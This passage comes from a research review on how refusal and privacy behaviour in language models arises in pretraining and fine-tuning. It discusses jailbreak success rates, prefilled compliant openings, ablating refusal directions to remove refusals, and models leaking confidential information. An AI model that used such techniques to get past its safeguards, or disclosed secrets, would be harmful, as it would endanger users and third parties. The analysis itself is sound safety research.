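More recent measurements confirm that refusals by base models are common, and that the rate varies a lot between families. In their work on pruning, Orgad and colleagues began each model's reply with a compliant opening and let the model continue. They then recorded how often the reply contained a refusal or a warning:

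| Model | Before fine-tuning | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 23% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 87% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after main pretraining | 33% | 87% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after mid-training | 45% | 87% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after long-context training | 50% | 87% |

These rates differ from ordinary refusal rates because the compliant opening makes refusal less likely, while counting warnings raises the total. A reply can include a warning that the request is illegal and still answer it. Du and colleagues measured an ordinary rate by giving base Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests without a compliant opening and counting only replies that began with a refusal. The rate was 21%.

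Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contains examples relevant to safety. The initial refusal rates are only weak evidence for this, because OLMo's 33% after main pretraining isn't far below Qwen2.5-32B's 40%. The difference is clearer after they prune the weights that support harmful answers, which raises the rate from 48% to 79% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 40% to 96% in Qwen2.5-32B, but lowers it from 33% to 8% in OLMo and from 23% to 13% in base Mistral. A likely explanation is that many of the apparent refusals in OLMo and Mistral were warnings attached to harmful answers, which disappeared along with the answers, whereas Qwen had already learned to refuse and did so in place of the harmful answers. OLMo seems to develop a similar tendency late in pretraining, since pruning it after long-context training raises its rate slightly, from 50% to 58%.

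OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can look there for the source of such habits. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the first few tokens of a reply determine what base OLMo-3-7B does next. To test refusal, the researchers used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to stop a Python process. They fixed the opening of the reply and let the model write the rest.

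When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both safe and unsafe requests. When it began with "Okay" and a comma, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe requests. Harmful responses fell to 0.2% when the reply began with a period, a blank line and "Okay", an opening Wang and colleagues had selected because it improved the model's mathematics. Refusals also became more selective, much like those of OLMo's chat versions. In one example, the model considered an unsafe request before replying and called it "a serious and illegal question".

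Base OLMo can already tell many unsafe requests from similar safe ones and respond accordingly, provided its reply begins in the right way. This supports the reuse view more directly than an overall refusal rate does. Fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour a great deal by making such openings more likely, without creating a new link between harm and refusal. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics works largely this way. In OLMo, it raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the trained model then continued much as the base model would have. They didn't run that comparison for safety training.

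OLMo doesn't show what a model learns from human text alone, however, because its mid-training data includes synthetic reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length. Of these traces, 83% begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues compared OLMo's activations as it wrote a reply after each opening with its activations on training documents. The activations moved closer to those for refusal text after "I'm sorry", and closer to those for reasoning traces after both versions of "Okay". The two versions had opposite effects on whether the model refused harmful requests, so this similarity can't fully explain when it refuses.

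In an experiment on mathematics, Wang and colleagues went further by replacing the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of OLMo's mid-training data and repeating that stage of training. When they made the new model begin its replies with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems in a standard set, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. Researchers could settle much of the argument about contamination in the same way, by deleting AI assistants' refusals from the data, retraining the model and measuring how often it still refused.

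*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related experiment that added material instead of removing it. The researchers trained their own base models and included regular reflections on safety in the training text for some of them. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions trained with the reflections. These rates measure harmful output rather than refusal, but they are direct evidence that the choice of pretraining data can make a base model safer.

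### Why directions can transfer and still differ

Du and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson found low cosine similarities between base and chat refusal directions, and the base direction had only a weak effect on Meta's chat model. These results seem to conflict with Kissane and colleagues' successful transfers. But Kissane and colleagues mainly moved a direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues moved one from the base model to the chat model.

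The earlier toy model, whose three coordinates are harm, an old refusal feature and a spare, shows how the first transfer can work while the second fails. Suppose that harmless prompts give (0, 0, 0) in both models, so that each model's refusal direction is its average over harmful prompts. That average is (5, 1, 0) in the base model and (1, 2, 4) in the chat model, where researchers measure at a token that carries little information about harm. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.30. The base model refuses when its old refusal feature reaches about 1, which is the average for harmful prompts, so it refuses roughly half of them. The chat model refuses when the sum of its second and third coordinates reaches 3.

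| Intervention | Refusal signal before | Refusal signal after | Level needed to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chat direction to the base model on a harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 1 | refuses |
| Ablate the chat direction in the base model on a harmful prompt | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | answers |
| Add the base direction to the chat model on a harmless prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 | answers |
| Ablate the base direction in the chat model on a harmful prompt | 6 | 5.73 | 3 | refuses |

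The chat direction works in the base model because it includes a good deal of the old refusal feature. The base direction mostly represents harm and includes too little of what the chat model's later layers respond to. In this example, fine-tuning kept the old feature, strengthened it and added a new one. A successful transfer into the base model is therefore evidence that part of the chat direction comes from pretraining, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning added.

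Real models fit this picture to different degrees. In the table below, the results for chat directions in base models and the whole LLaMA 1 row come from Kissane and colleagues. The percentages come from Du and colleagues.

| Model family | Chat direction in the base model | Base direction ablated in the chat model, harmful requests | Base direction added to the chat model, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
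| LLaMA 1 7B | induces refusal, but ablation fails | ablation fails | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | refusals fall from 98% to 95% | refusals rise from 0% to 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | induces and removes refusal | refusals fall from 98% to 87% | refusals rise from 2% to 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | induces and removes refusal | refusals fall from 85% to 13% | refusals rise from 3% to 27% |

The two studies also used different prompts. Kissane and colleagues tested models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, while Du and colleagues used AdvBench both to extract their directions and to test them. This difference alone could change some of the numbers, though probably not the overall pattern.

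The low cosines that Du and colleagues report come from Llama-3.1-8B. For that model, they took all the directions from the same layer, but at the fourth-to-last token of the prompt in the base model and at the last token in Meta's chat model. With the simple template they gave the base model, the fourth-to-last token is probably at or near the end of the user's request. If Zhao and colleagues' findings about those two positions also hold for base models, the low cosine partly reflects the difference between harm and refusal, not just a difference between the two models. The base direction also accounts for little of the base model's own refusing. Ablating it in the base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, so it is not surprising that ablating it in the chat model didn't stop refusals.

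Gemma 2 9B is a fairer test, because its base and chat directions both come from the same layer and the last token. It also fits the toy example best. The chat direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base direction has only a small effect on the chat model. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the base model's mechanism and added to it.

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction fails to transfer in Qwen as well, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Ablating it removed most of the chat model's refusals, and ablating the chat model's own direction did only somewhat better, reducing refusals to 4%. In this family, transfer works from base to chat and from chat to base, at least for ablation, so Qwen 1.5 0.5B is probably the best example of a chat model that reuses its base model's refusal mechanism. But its pretraining probably included instruction data, and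 the mechanism may have come from there.

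## Whether pretraining or fine-tuning determines the safety behaviour

Finding out where the Qwen models' refusals came from would take a second pretraining run without the instruction data, since examining the finished models can't settle it. Most of the evidence so far has a similar weakness, because it compares a base model with its chat version, and the two differ by several training stages. Experiments that change either pretraining or fine-tuning and hold the other fixed are more informative.

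If safety fine-tuning mostly activates features from pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change how a model behaves after the same fine-tuning. Different fine-tuning methods applied to the same base model should also produce refusals from much the same features. If fine-tuning instead builds its own representations, the model's behaviour should depend less on the pretraining data and more on the fine-tuning method.

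### Changing the text a model learns from

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. They scored the text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote moderately harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) to explain the harm. For example, a gallery page for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows. They turned the worst pages (4 and 5) into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other refuses. They then turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethics of such requests.

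The models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. At that point the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, was low and similar for models with standard and with modified pretraining. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that has nothing to do with safety:

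| Pretraining data | Attack success after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Since the later stages were the same, these differences come from pretraining, and the first prediction held. The reuse view can also explain why the model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. If refusal depends on recognising harm, and models learn to recognise harm from text about it, then removing the harmful pages leaves less knowledge for safety fine-tuning to reuse. But the difference is only five points, which could easily be normal variation between training runs.

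The refusal dialogues are a weaker test because they teach the model to refuse during pretraining, which fine-tuning would normally do. Their effect is evidence that refusals learned in pretraining hold up better against attacks, but ordinary web text contains few such dialogues. The rewritten pages are closer to what a base model might normally learn from, since they mostly explain harm and don't show an assistant refusing. Adding them to the safest pages lowered attack success by about 10 points, slightly more than the 8.5 points from the refusal dialogues.

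### Harmfulness tags in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues also marked harmful passages with a special token, a harmfulness tag, which they inserted at random positions, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. They never inserted it in safe passages. A model trained on this text learns to predict the tag near harmful content. As the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next.

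Maini and colleagues tested whether the tags have to come early by comparing a model pretrained with the tags to one that had standard pretraining and was trained on them only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and about 30% against the second. The researchers conclude that safety added only in fine-tuning is superficial.

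The gap is large, but the timing of the tags is probably not the only difference between the two models. The model with tags in pretraining also had some in instruction tuning. Its 8% attack success rate matches the full recipe's 8.4%, so it may also have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral education data in that recipe. If so, the two models have different baselines. Tags in pretraining would have lowered attack success from 20.0% to 8.4%, or about 12 points, and tags in fine-tuning would have lowered it from 38.8% to 30%, or about 9 points. Tags in pretraining would still have removed a larger share of the failures, but most of the gap between 8% and 30% would come from the other data. A model trained on the full data, with tags only in fine-tuning, would show how much timing matters.

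Pretraining interventions also usually involve far more text than fine-tuning interventions, so they may work better because they use more data, not because they come earlier.

### When in pretraining the safety data starts

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* partly separates the effect of the safety data's timing from the effect of its amount. It uses the same kinds of safety data and the same model size, with a budget of 600 billion tokens. The models learn from safe text only until the safety data is added, which happens at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Every model then gets the same safety fine-tuning and mathematics training.

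The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the text:

| Stage of training | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | around 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |

Among the base models, the one that never saw the safety data was the least safe with ordinary sampling. This agrees with what Maini and colleagues found for models trained on only the safest pages. Starting the safety data at 0% of pretraining, which gives the model the most of it, wasn't always best, so timing seems to matter as well as amount. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn general concepts first, so that it can build on them when it sees the safety data. That would be a kind of reuse within pretraining, though they didn't test this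 explanation.

Linear probes could tell safe web text from harmful web text more accurately the earlier the safety data started, especially when the data included tags. So the model whose activations separated harmful text most cleanly wasn't the safest with ordinary sampling. This is a problem for a simple version of the reuse view, in which a clearer representation of harm should make refusals more reliable after the same fine-tuning.

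With SafeBeam, clearer separation did go with safer output. SafeBeam links recognition to behaviour from outside the model, by steering away from text that the model predicts will carry a harm tag. Ordinary sampling has only the link that the model learned in training. The results therefore fit quite well with the intermediate view that better recognition helps if something connects it to the model's behaviour.

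However, the tags themselves may partly explain the probe results. The final layer's activations determine which token the model predicts next, so a model that has learned to predict a harm tag must have information about harm in that layer. This could make a probe more accurate even if the model doesn't understand harm any better. The trends were similar in the first and middle layers, but the separation there was weaker, and without tags, starting early helped only slightly.

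### Evil, flattery and rudeness in an ordinary pretraining run

These experiments deliberately added safety data to pretraining, so they are weak evidence about what a model learns from an ordinary mix of text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo-3-7B at 17 points in its pretraining for directions that represent four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). If the persona selection model is correct and chat models get their character from pretraining, such directions should exist in the base model and still work after fine-tuning.

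To bring out a trait in a base model, the researchers described a character. One description was of a man named Alex who intends to cause harm, and the model continued a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model checked that each continuation was coherent and showed the trait. The trait's direction v is the difference of means between these continuations and ones about an Alex with the opposite character. To steer with it, they changed the activation h at one layer:

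h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

μ is the average length of the activations in the steered model, and c sets the strength. Scaling by μ matters because activations can grow a lot over pretraining, so a push of fixed size would have a weaker effect in a late checkpoint than in an early one.

The first directions usable for steering appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, since before that point the model couldn't write well enough for the method to work. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from very early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. These results are what the reuse view predicts, and they agree with the early formation of OLMo-3's moral subspace.

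Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through all the later stages, which is somewhat too strong. The earliest directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions in the base model, so they shared about 9% of their squared length (0.3²). That overlap was enough for steering, but the directions changed a great deal. A direction can apparently change that much and keep some of its old effect, so low cosines between base and chat refusal directions don't rule out that some of the old effect remains.

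The results mostly held up in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of its pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Heavier safety training doesn't seem to explain why the early evil directions failed, since Apertus's chat model was generally easier to steer than OLMo's. Evil is the trait closest to the subject of harmful requests, so the exception weakens the case for reuse where it matters most for safety. None of the four traits is refusal, and a model could get its concept of an evil character from pretraining but still learn in fine-tuning when to refuse a request.

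Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used OLMo's checkpoints from each stage of fine-tuning to find where steering became less effective. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impolite direction. The evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect in preference training, and reinforcement learning reduced it little further. Orgad and colleagues found that OLMo's harmful answers also began to depend on a small, separable set of weights after preference training. However, Reblitz-Richardson reports that OLMo's moral directions rotate in supervised fine-tuning and then hardly move. Perhaps preference training mainly changes how much existing directions influence the model's output and barely changes the directions themselves. That would be close to the reuse view, though the three studies measured different things.

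### Different fine-tuning methods on the same base model

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks when only the random seed of fine-tuning differs. Models from separate pretraining runs have fewer of these failures in common. This fits the view that safety fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining, but it also fits any view on which fine-tuning builds on the weights it starts from. Changing the fine-tuning method is a much bigger change than changing the seed.

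Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models in three ways. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the reasoning version of it, the example responses first reason about whether the request is safe. The third method, ORPO, is a form of preference training. The table gives attack success on 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks:

| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
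|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuning method made more difference here than the base model. Averaged over the three base models, attack success ranges from 15% with ORPO to 42% with supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the three methods, it ranges only from 29% for Gemma to 38% for Llama. But ORPO may have produced safer models partly because it had more safety data. It used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while the two supervised versions used 4,000 from BeaverTails and 16,000 harmless prompts.

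The base model mattered more on a second set of 420 prompts, which mixes direct requests with several kinds of jailbreak. Supervised fine-tuning reduced attack success from 33% to 7% in Qwen, from 66% to 34% in Llama, and from 72% to 31% in Gemma. The same fine-tuning produced the safest model from the base model that already refused the most, as the reuse view predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues then computed refusal directions at each layer from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three model families, fine-tuning moved the direction away from the base model's. The three fine-tuning methods also produced different directions, with those from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO the most alike. In Gemma, all three directions became more similar again in the middle layers, and the cosine similarity between the supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. The directions converged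 least in Llama.

The second prediction therefore failed in its simplest form. If the base model had one ready-made refusal feature and each method only switched it on, the three directions should have been almost identical. But the methods might also combine the same old features in different proportions. Suppose one method builds its direction from three parts of feature A and one part of feature B, and another method does the reverse. If A and B are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, even though neither method has created anything new:

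cosine = (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10) = 6/10

The reasoning version may also differ from the other two simply because it decides whether to refuse later, after it has reasoned about the request. If the researchers measured at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues' method does, they would have captured the refusal decision in the other two versions but not in this one. In both Llama and Qwen, the size of the direction rose gradually over the layers in the reasoning version, whereas it peaked in the middle layers in the other two. That difference might reflect a different mechanism or just the later decision.

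The same study offers some evidence that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues transplanted activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on refusal. In eight of the nine fine-tuned models, even the first layer had a positive effect. They suggest that concepts of harm are therefore already in place before fine-tuning. But a first layer mostly encodes which words are in the prompt, so transplanting its activations may do little more than swap the words. The evidence also comes only from fine-tuned models.

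Their steering results are more relevant to distinguishing recognition from refusal. They steered at the layers where the refusal direction was largest, which they associate with recognising harm. They also steered at the layers with the strongest causal effect, which they associate with refusing. In the reasoning version of Gemma, steering at the recognition layers lowered attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 at the refusal layers. This could mean that a stronger signal of harm leads to more refusals through a link built by fine-tuning. However, the recognition layers came earlier in the model, so the added direction also had more layers in which to take effect.

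### Preference training and the separability of preferences

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of preference training on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The training data ranks responses by general quality, not specifically by safety. The paper's "base models" had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the study can show how preference training affects the representations a model already has, but not whether those came from pretraining.

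For each prompt, Sinha and colleagues subtracted the activation at the end of the worse response from the activation at the end of the better one. They then trained a probe to distinguish these differences from their negatives. A probe that does this well can tell from the activations which of two responses people would prefer. Fine-tuning with KTO or GRPO made preferences easier to detect than in the starting model, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to detect in the Llama and Qwen models.

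They also trained crosscoders on each model before and after preference training. Under every method, most of the starting model's features survived, though DPO tended to rotate the shared features and ORPO weakened many of them. The reuse view predicts that most features will survive, but this result is weak evidence for it because the setup favoured survival. The researchers trained only small, low-rank updates to the attention weights, which leaves less room for new features than full fine-tuning does, and their crosscoders reserved 6% of the features to be shared.

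ORPO may have made Llama's preferences harder to read because it damaged most of the model's abilities. The model's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. DPO is more informative because it also made Llama's preferences harder to read, but the benchmark score rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45. As with the timing of safety data, changes in what a probe could read didn't match changes in how the model behaved. DPO may have moved the information into a form that a linear probe reads less well, or the model may never have relied on the part that the probe was reading. Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the features, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

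## Whether privacy works the same way as harm

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns harmful requests. Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous more or less whoever asks for them, so a model can often decide whether to refuse by recognising the topic. Keeping a secret requires a different judgement, because the topic alone isn't enough to decide whether to share it.

### The same secret told twice

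*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) gives the example of Steve, who confides in his close friend Nancy about his struggles with his sexual orientation. This is fine, but if Nancy then tells Bob, she violates Steve's privacy, even though the information is the same.

Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory, describes such cases with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the set of terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with consent. When Nancy tells Bob, the type of information and the person it is about stay the same, but the sender and recipient change, and Nancy breaks the terms on which Steve told her.

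This makes privacy harder to represent than a list of sensitive topics. Suppose a model gives each type of information and each recipient a score, and withholds the information if the sum exceeds a limit. A diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to a bank, while an account balance may go to a bank but not to a doctor. The scores would have to satisfy four conditions:

diagnosis + doctor < limit

balance + bank < limit

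diagnosis + bank > limit

balance + doctor > limit

Adding the first two lines puts the total of all four scores below twice the limit. Adding the last two puts the same total above it, so no set of scores can satisfy all four lines. The model therefore needs to represent the combination, such as health information going to someone with no part in the patient's care. Pretraining surely teaches a model what diagnoses and banks are, but it is less clear that it teaches which combinations are acceptable in a form that fine-tuning can reuse.

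(Some harmful requests depend on context too. A question about lethal doses means one thing from a nurse and another from someone planning a murder. But this is the exception for harm and the rule for privacy.)

### Memorised personal data

Much of the research on privacy in language models is about a different problem, that models memorise personal details from their training data and can repeat them. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on emails from the energy company Enron and then gave it 13,200 prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". The model produced the correct address 5.15% of the time.

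To stop this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer where a probe could best tell text containing email addresses from other text. Ablating the 2,000 features most active on email addresses cut the leaks to 0.01%, and steering away from email addresses cut the leaks to zero. The model's average score on three question-answering benchmarks barely changed.

Like the personal-question feature in the Gemma crosscoder, these features respond to a kind of content, regardless of who receives it. Ablating them would presumably also stop the model from giving a customer a helpdesk's address. The benchmarks wouldn't detect this, because they test general knowledge, science and physical reasoning. A method like this can prevent a model from repeating memorised data even if the model doesn't understand contextual integrity.

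### Looking for a privacy direction

Wang, Xiong and Shu looked for a representation of contextual integrity in the chat versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. They ended each prompt with the question of whether the practice was acceptable from a privacy standpoint, and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes on these activations separated the acceptable scenarios from the unacceptable ones almost perfectly.

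They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences in activations within each pair. They tested the resulting directions on ConfAIde, a separate benchmark of contextual privacy, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One principal component scored 0.43 and three scored 0.77, while five or ten scored slightly lower than three. Wang and colleagues conclude that contextual privacy, unlike honesty or safety in earlier work, can't be captured by a single direction.

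Their other results give reason to doubt this. A linear probe trained on the same scenarios uses only one direction, yet it scored up to 0.84 on ConfAIde, higher than three principal components did.

The first component may have done badly because, as they describe the method, they subtracted the average difference before looking for the main direction of variation. The average difference is the most natural candidate for a privacy direction. Suppose two pairs have differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component then lies along the second coordinate and misses the change of 4 that both pairs share. Arditi and colleagues' difference of means would have kept that change, so these scores don't show that privacy takes more directions than harm does.

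### Separate subspaces for type, recipient and terms

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied one parameter of contextual integrity at a time (information type, recipient or transmission principle). For each parameter, they wrote 100 contexts with five variants each. In one context, someone asks a coworker about Jordan's chronic illness, and the person asking is a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist, depending on the variant. For each parameter, they then found the four-dimensional subspace that best separates the five variants.

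In all four models, the recipient subspace identified the recipient almost perfectly but identified the other two parameters only about 20% of the time, which is chance for five options. The subspaces for information type and transmission principle were just as selective.

This suggests that the models represent the three parameters separately. It is weaker evidence that they represent privacy norms, because the variants use different words, and a model that only represents "journalist" and "stranger" as different kinds of person would pass the test. As the example of the doctor and the bank shows, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the combination of information type and recipient. The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well the subspaces capture the parameters. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so some subspace will separate almost any five groups of 100 examples.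 The test is convincing only if the researchers chose each subspace without using the examples they scored.

The study also can't show that pretraining supplied these directions, because all four models had already been instruction-tuned. A base model can very likely distinguish a journalist from a doctor, but it might not represent which of them should hear about Jordan's illness. All four models have public base versions, so repeating the measurements on those would be a fairly easy way to find out.

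### Secrets that a model gives away

Wang and colleagues then tested models' behaviour in 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for discretion. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has told him in confidence about an eating disorder. Another colleague asks why Alex has been away so much. Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 85 of the 200 scenarios (42.5%). If the judge, another language model, counted leaks only where sharing was wrong, then Llama leaked in 85 of the 100 scenarios that called for discretion. On 270 ConfAIde scenarios, the four models leaked in 24% to 39% of cases.

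The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap", in which a model represents the norm but doesn't act on it. It resembles the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions in chat models. However, the probing prompts asked for a privacy judgement, and the role-play prompts didn't. The model may represent the norm only when something raises the subject. If so, it leaked the secret because it didn't recognise that the secret should be kept, rather than because it failed to act on the norm. Applying the probe to the activations just before Cameron's reply would help to distinguish these explanations. The role-play also makes leaks harder to interpret, because the model's instructions were to answer as Cameron would, and people sometimes give secrets away.

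To close the gap, Wang and colleagues steered the model along three directions at once, one for each parameter, all at the same strength α. They also tried each direction alone. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B leaked:

| Steering | Role-play scenarios (α = 1) | ConfAIde (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 24.1% |
| Information type only | 23.0% | 58.5% |
| Recipient only | 18.5% | 62.6% |
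| Transmission principle only | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| All three | 0.5% or 5% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the result for all three directions on the role-play scenarios as 5% in some places and 0.5% in others. Its reported relative reduction of 98.8% matches only the lower figure (1 − 0.5/42.5).

On ConfAIde, steering along each direction alone made the model leak more, but steering along all three together nearly stopped the leaks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the three directions complement each other. The combined steering may instead have damaged the model so much that it could no longer give useful answers, which would also reduce leaks. On 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy, steering along all three directions at α = 0.5 lowered the model's average helpfulness from 4.58 to 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. At α = 1 it fell to 1.00.

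The judge rated 90% of the steered role-play replies as appropriate, so the damage may have been less severe there. But Wang and colleagues compared their method only with alternatives that used a privacy direction. Without a comparison with random directions of the same total size, it's hard to know how much the choice of directions mattered. In Llama 2, steering along all three directions at α = 1 increased leaks on ConfAIde from 23.7% to 43.3%.

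### A privacy probe before and after instruction tuning

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) comes closer to testing where such representations come from. Das and Fioretto trained probes to detect requests that try to extract private information from an AI agent. In their main scenario, the agent discusses a patient's claim with an insurance agent. It is allowed to describe the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the patient's medical history.

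They trained the probes on the base model Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to its instruction-tuned version. The probes became less accurate at most layers but stayed accurate at several later layers. Results for the 14-billion-parameter model were similar. So the base model already had information that distinguishes the two kinds of request, and some of it kept the same form through instruction tuning.

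This mildly supports reuse, but the probes may have detected something simpler than a privacy norm. The data paired 40 forbidden and 40 permitted requests with 200 patient profiles. The researchers kept identical pairs out of the test set, but the same request could appear in both training and testing with different profiles, so a probe could do well by learning to recognise the 80 requests. The recipient also never changed, so the test left out the combinations of information and recipient that make privacy different from harm, and the topic of a request was enough to decide whether it was allowed. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, combining probes for the individual forbidden topics gave an accuracy of up to 98%.

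Das and Fioretto also tested whether a probe trained to detect harm could detect privacy violations. They trained the probe on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, then applied it to the insurance requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy never exceeded 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that the model represents harm and privacy violations differently. But the researchers had reworded the permitted and forbidden requests in the same jailbreak style, so a probe that had partly learned to detect that style would have confused the two kinds of request.

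Even privacy directions from different settings had little in common. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, the direction for the insurance scenario was nearly orthogonal to the direction for an agent that schedules interviews and must not reveal when its user is busy. Das and Fioretto conclude that no universal privacy direction exists. However, much of the difference could come from the scenarios' very different topics, medical records and calendars. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions also vary between categories of risk, so privacy may differ from harm only in degree in this respect.

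### Fine-tuning that damages privacy but not safety

If keeping secrets and refusing harmful requests depended on the same internal mechanism, damage to one should usually affect the other. Goel, Emde and colleagues found in *Privacy Collapse* (2026) that harmless-looking fine-tuning can severely damage privacy, and that safety can stay almost unchanged when privacy declines.

They generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant and two equally useful responses to each. In the control version, the assistant asks permission before looking through the user's emails or files. In the helpful version, it uses whatever is relevant without asking. Neither version violates privacy, since a personal assistant may reasonably do either.

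Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five OpenAI models and Llama-3-8B on each version and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to disclose sensitive information. They report relative changes:

change = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

Training on the helpful responses lowered accuracy by 70.2% on average, and by 98.1% in GPT-4o-mini. Training on the control responses lowered it by less than 1.5%. The two sets of responses differ mainly in whether the assistant asks first, so this is strong evidence that proactive helpfulness caused the drop. On a second benchmark, which tests whether a model brings up details from earlier conversations where they don't belong, the models trained on the helpful responses scored 15% lower on average.

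Existing datasets had smaller effects. Training on emotional conversations lowered PrivacyLens accuracy by 24.3% in GPT-4o-mini and 20.4% in GPT-4.1-mini. Customer-support conversations lowered it by 17.1% and 18.9%. Code with added statements that print internal variables lowered it by about 20%, although the code has nothing to do with people. School mathematics problems made almost no difference (1.7%).

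The models trained on emotional and customer-support conversations changed by at most 2% on AgentHarm, a safety benchmark of explicitly malicious tasks. Goel and colleagues conclude that privacy can fail independently of safety. This is probably right about behaviour, at least for privacy losses of around 20%. They didn't report AgentHarm results for the models that lost 70%. The result is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because both kinds of restraint could depend on one internal signal. Suppose the model holds back when that signal exceeds 3. An openly malicious task might produce a signal of 8 and a delicate privacy case a signal of 4. Fine-tuning that lowers every signal by 2 would then make the model leak the secret but still refuse the malicious task.

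### What happens to the privacy direction

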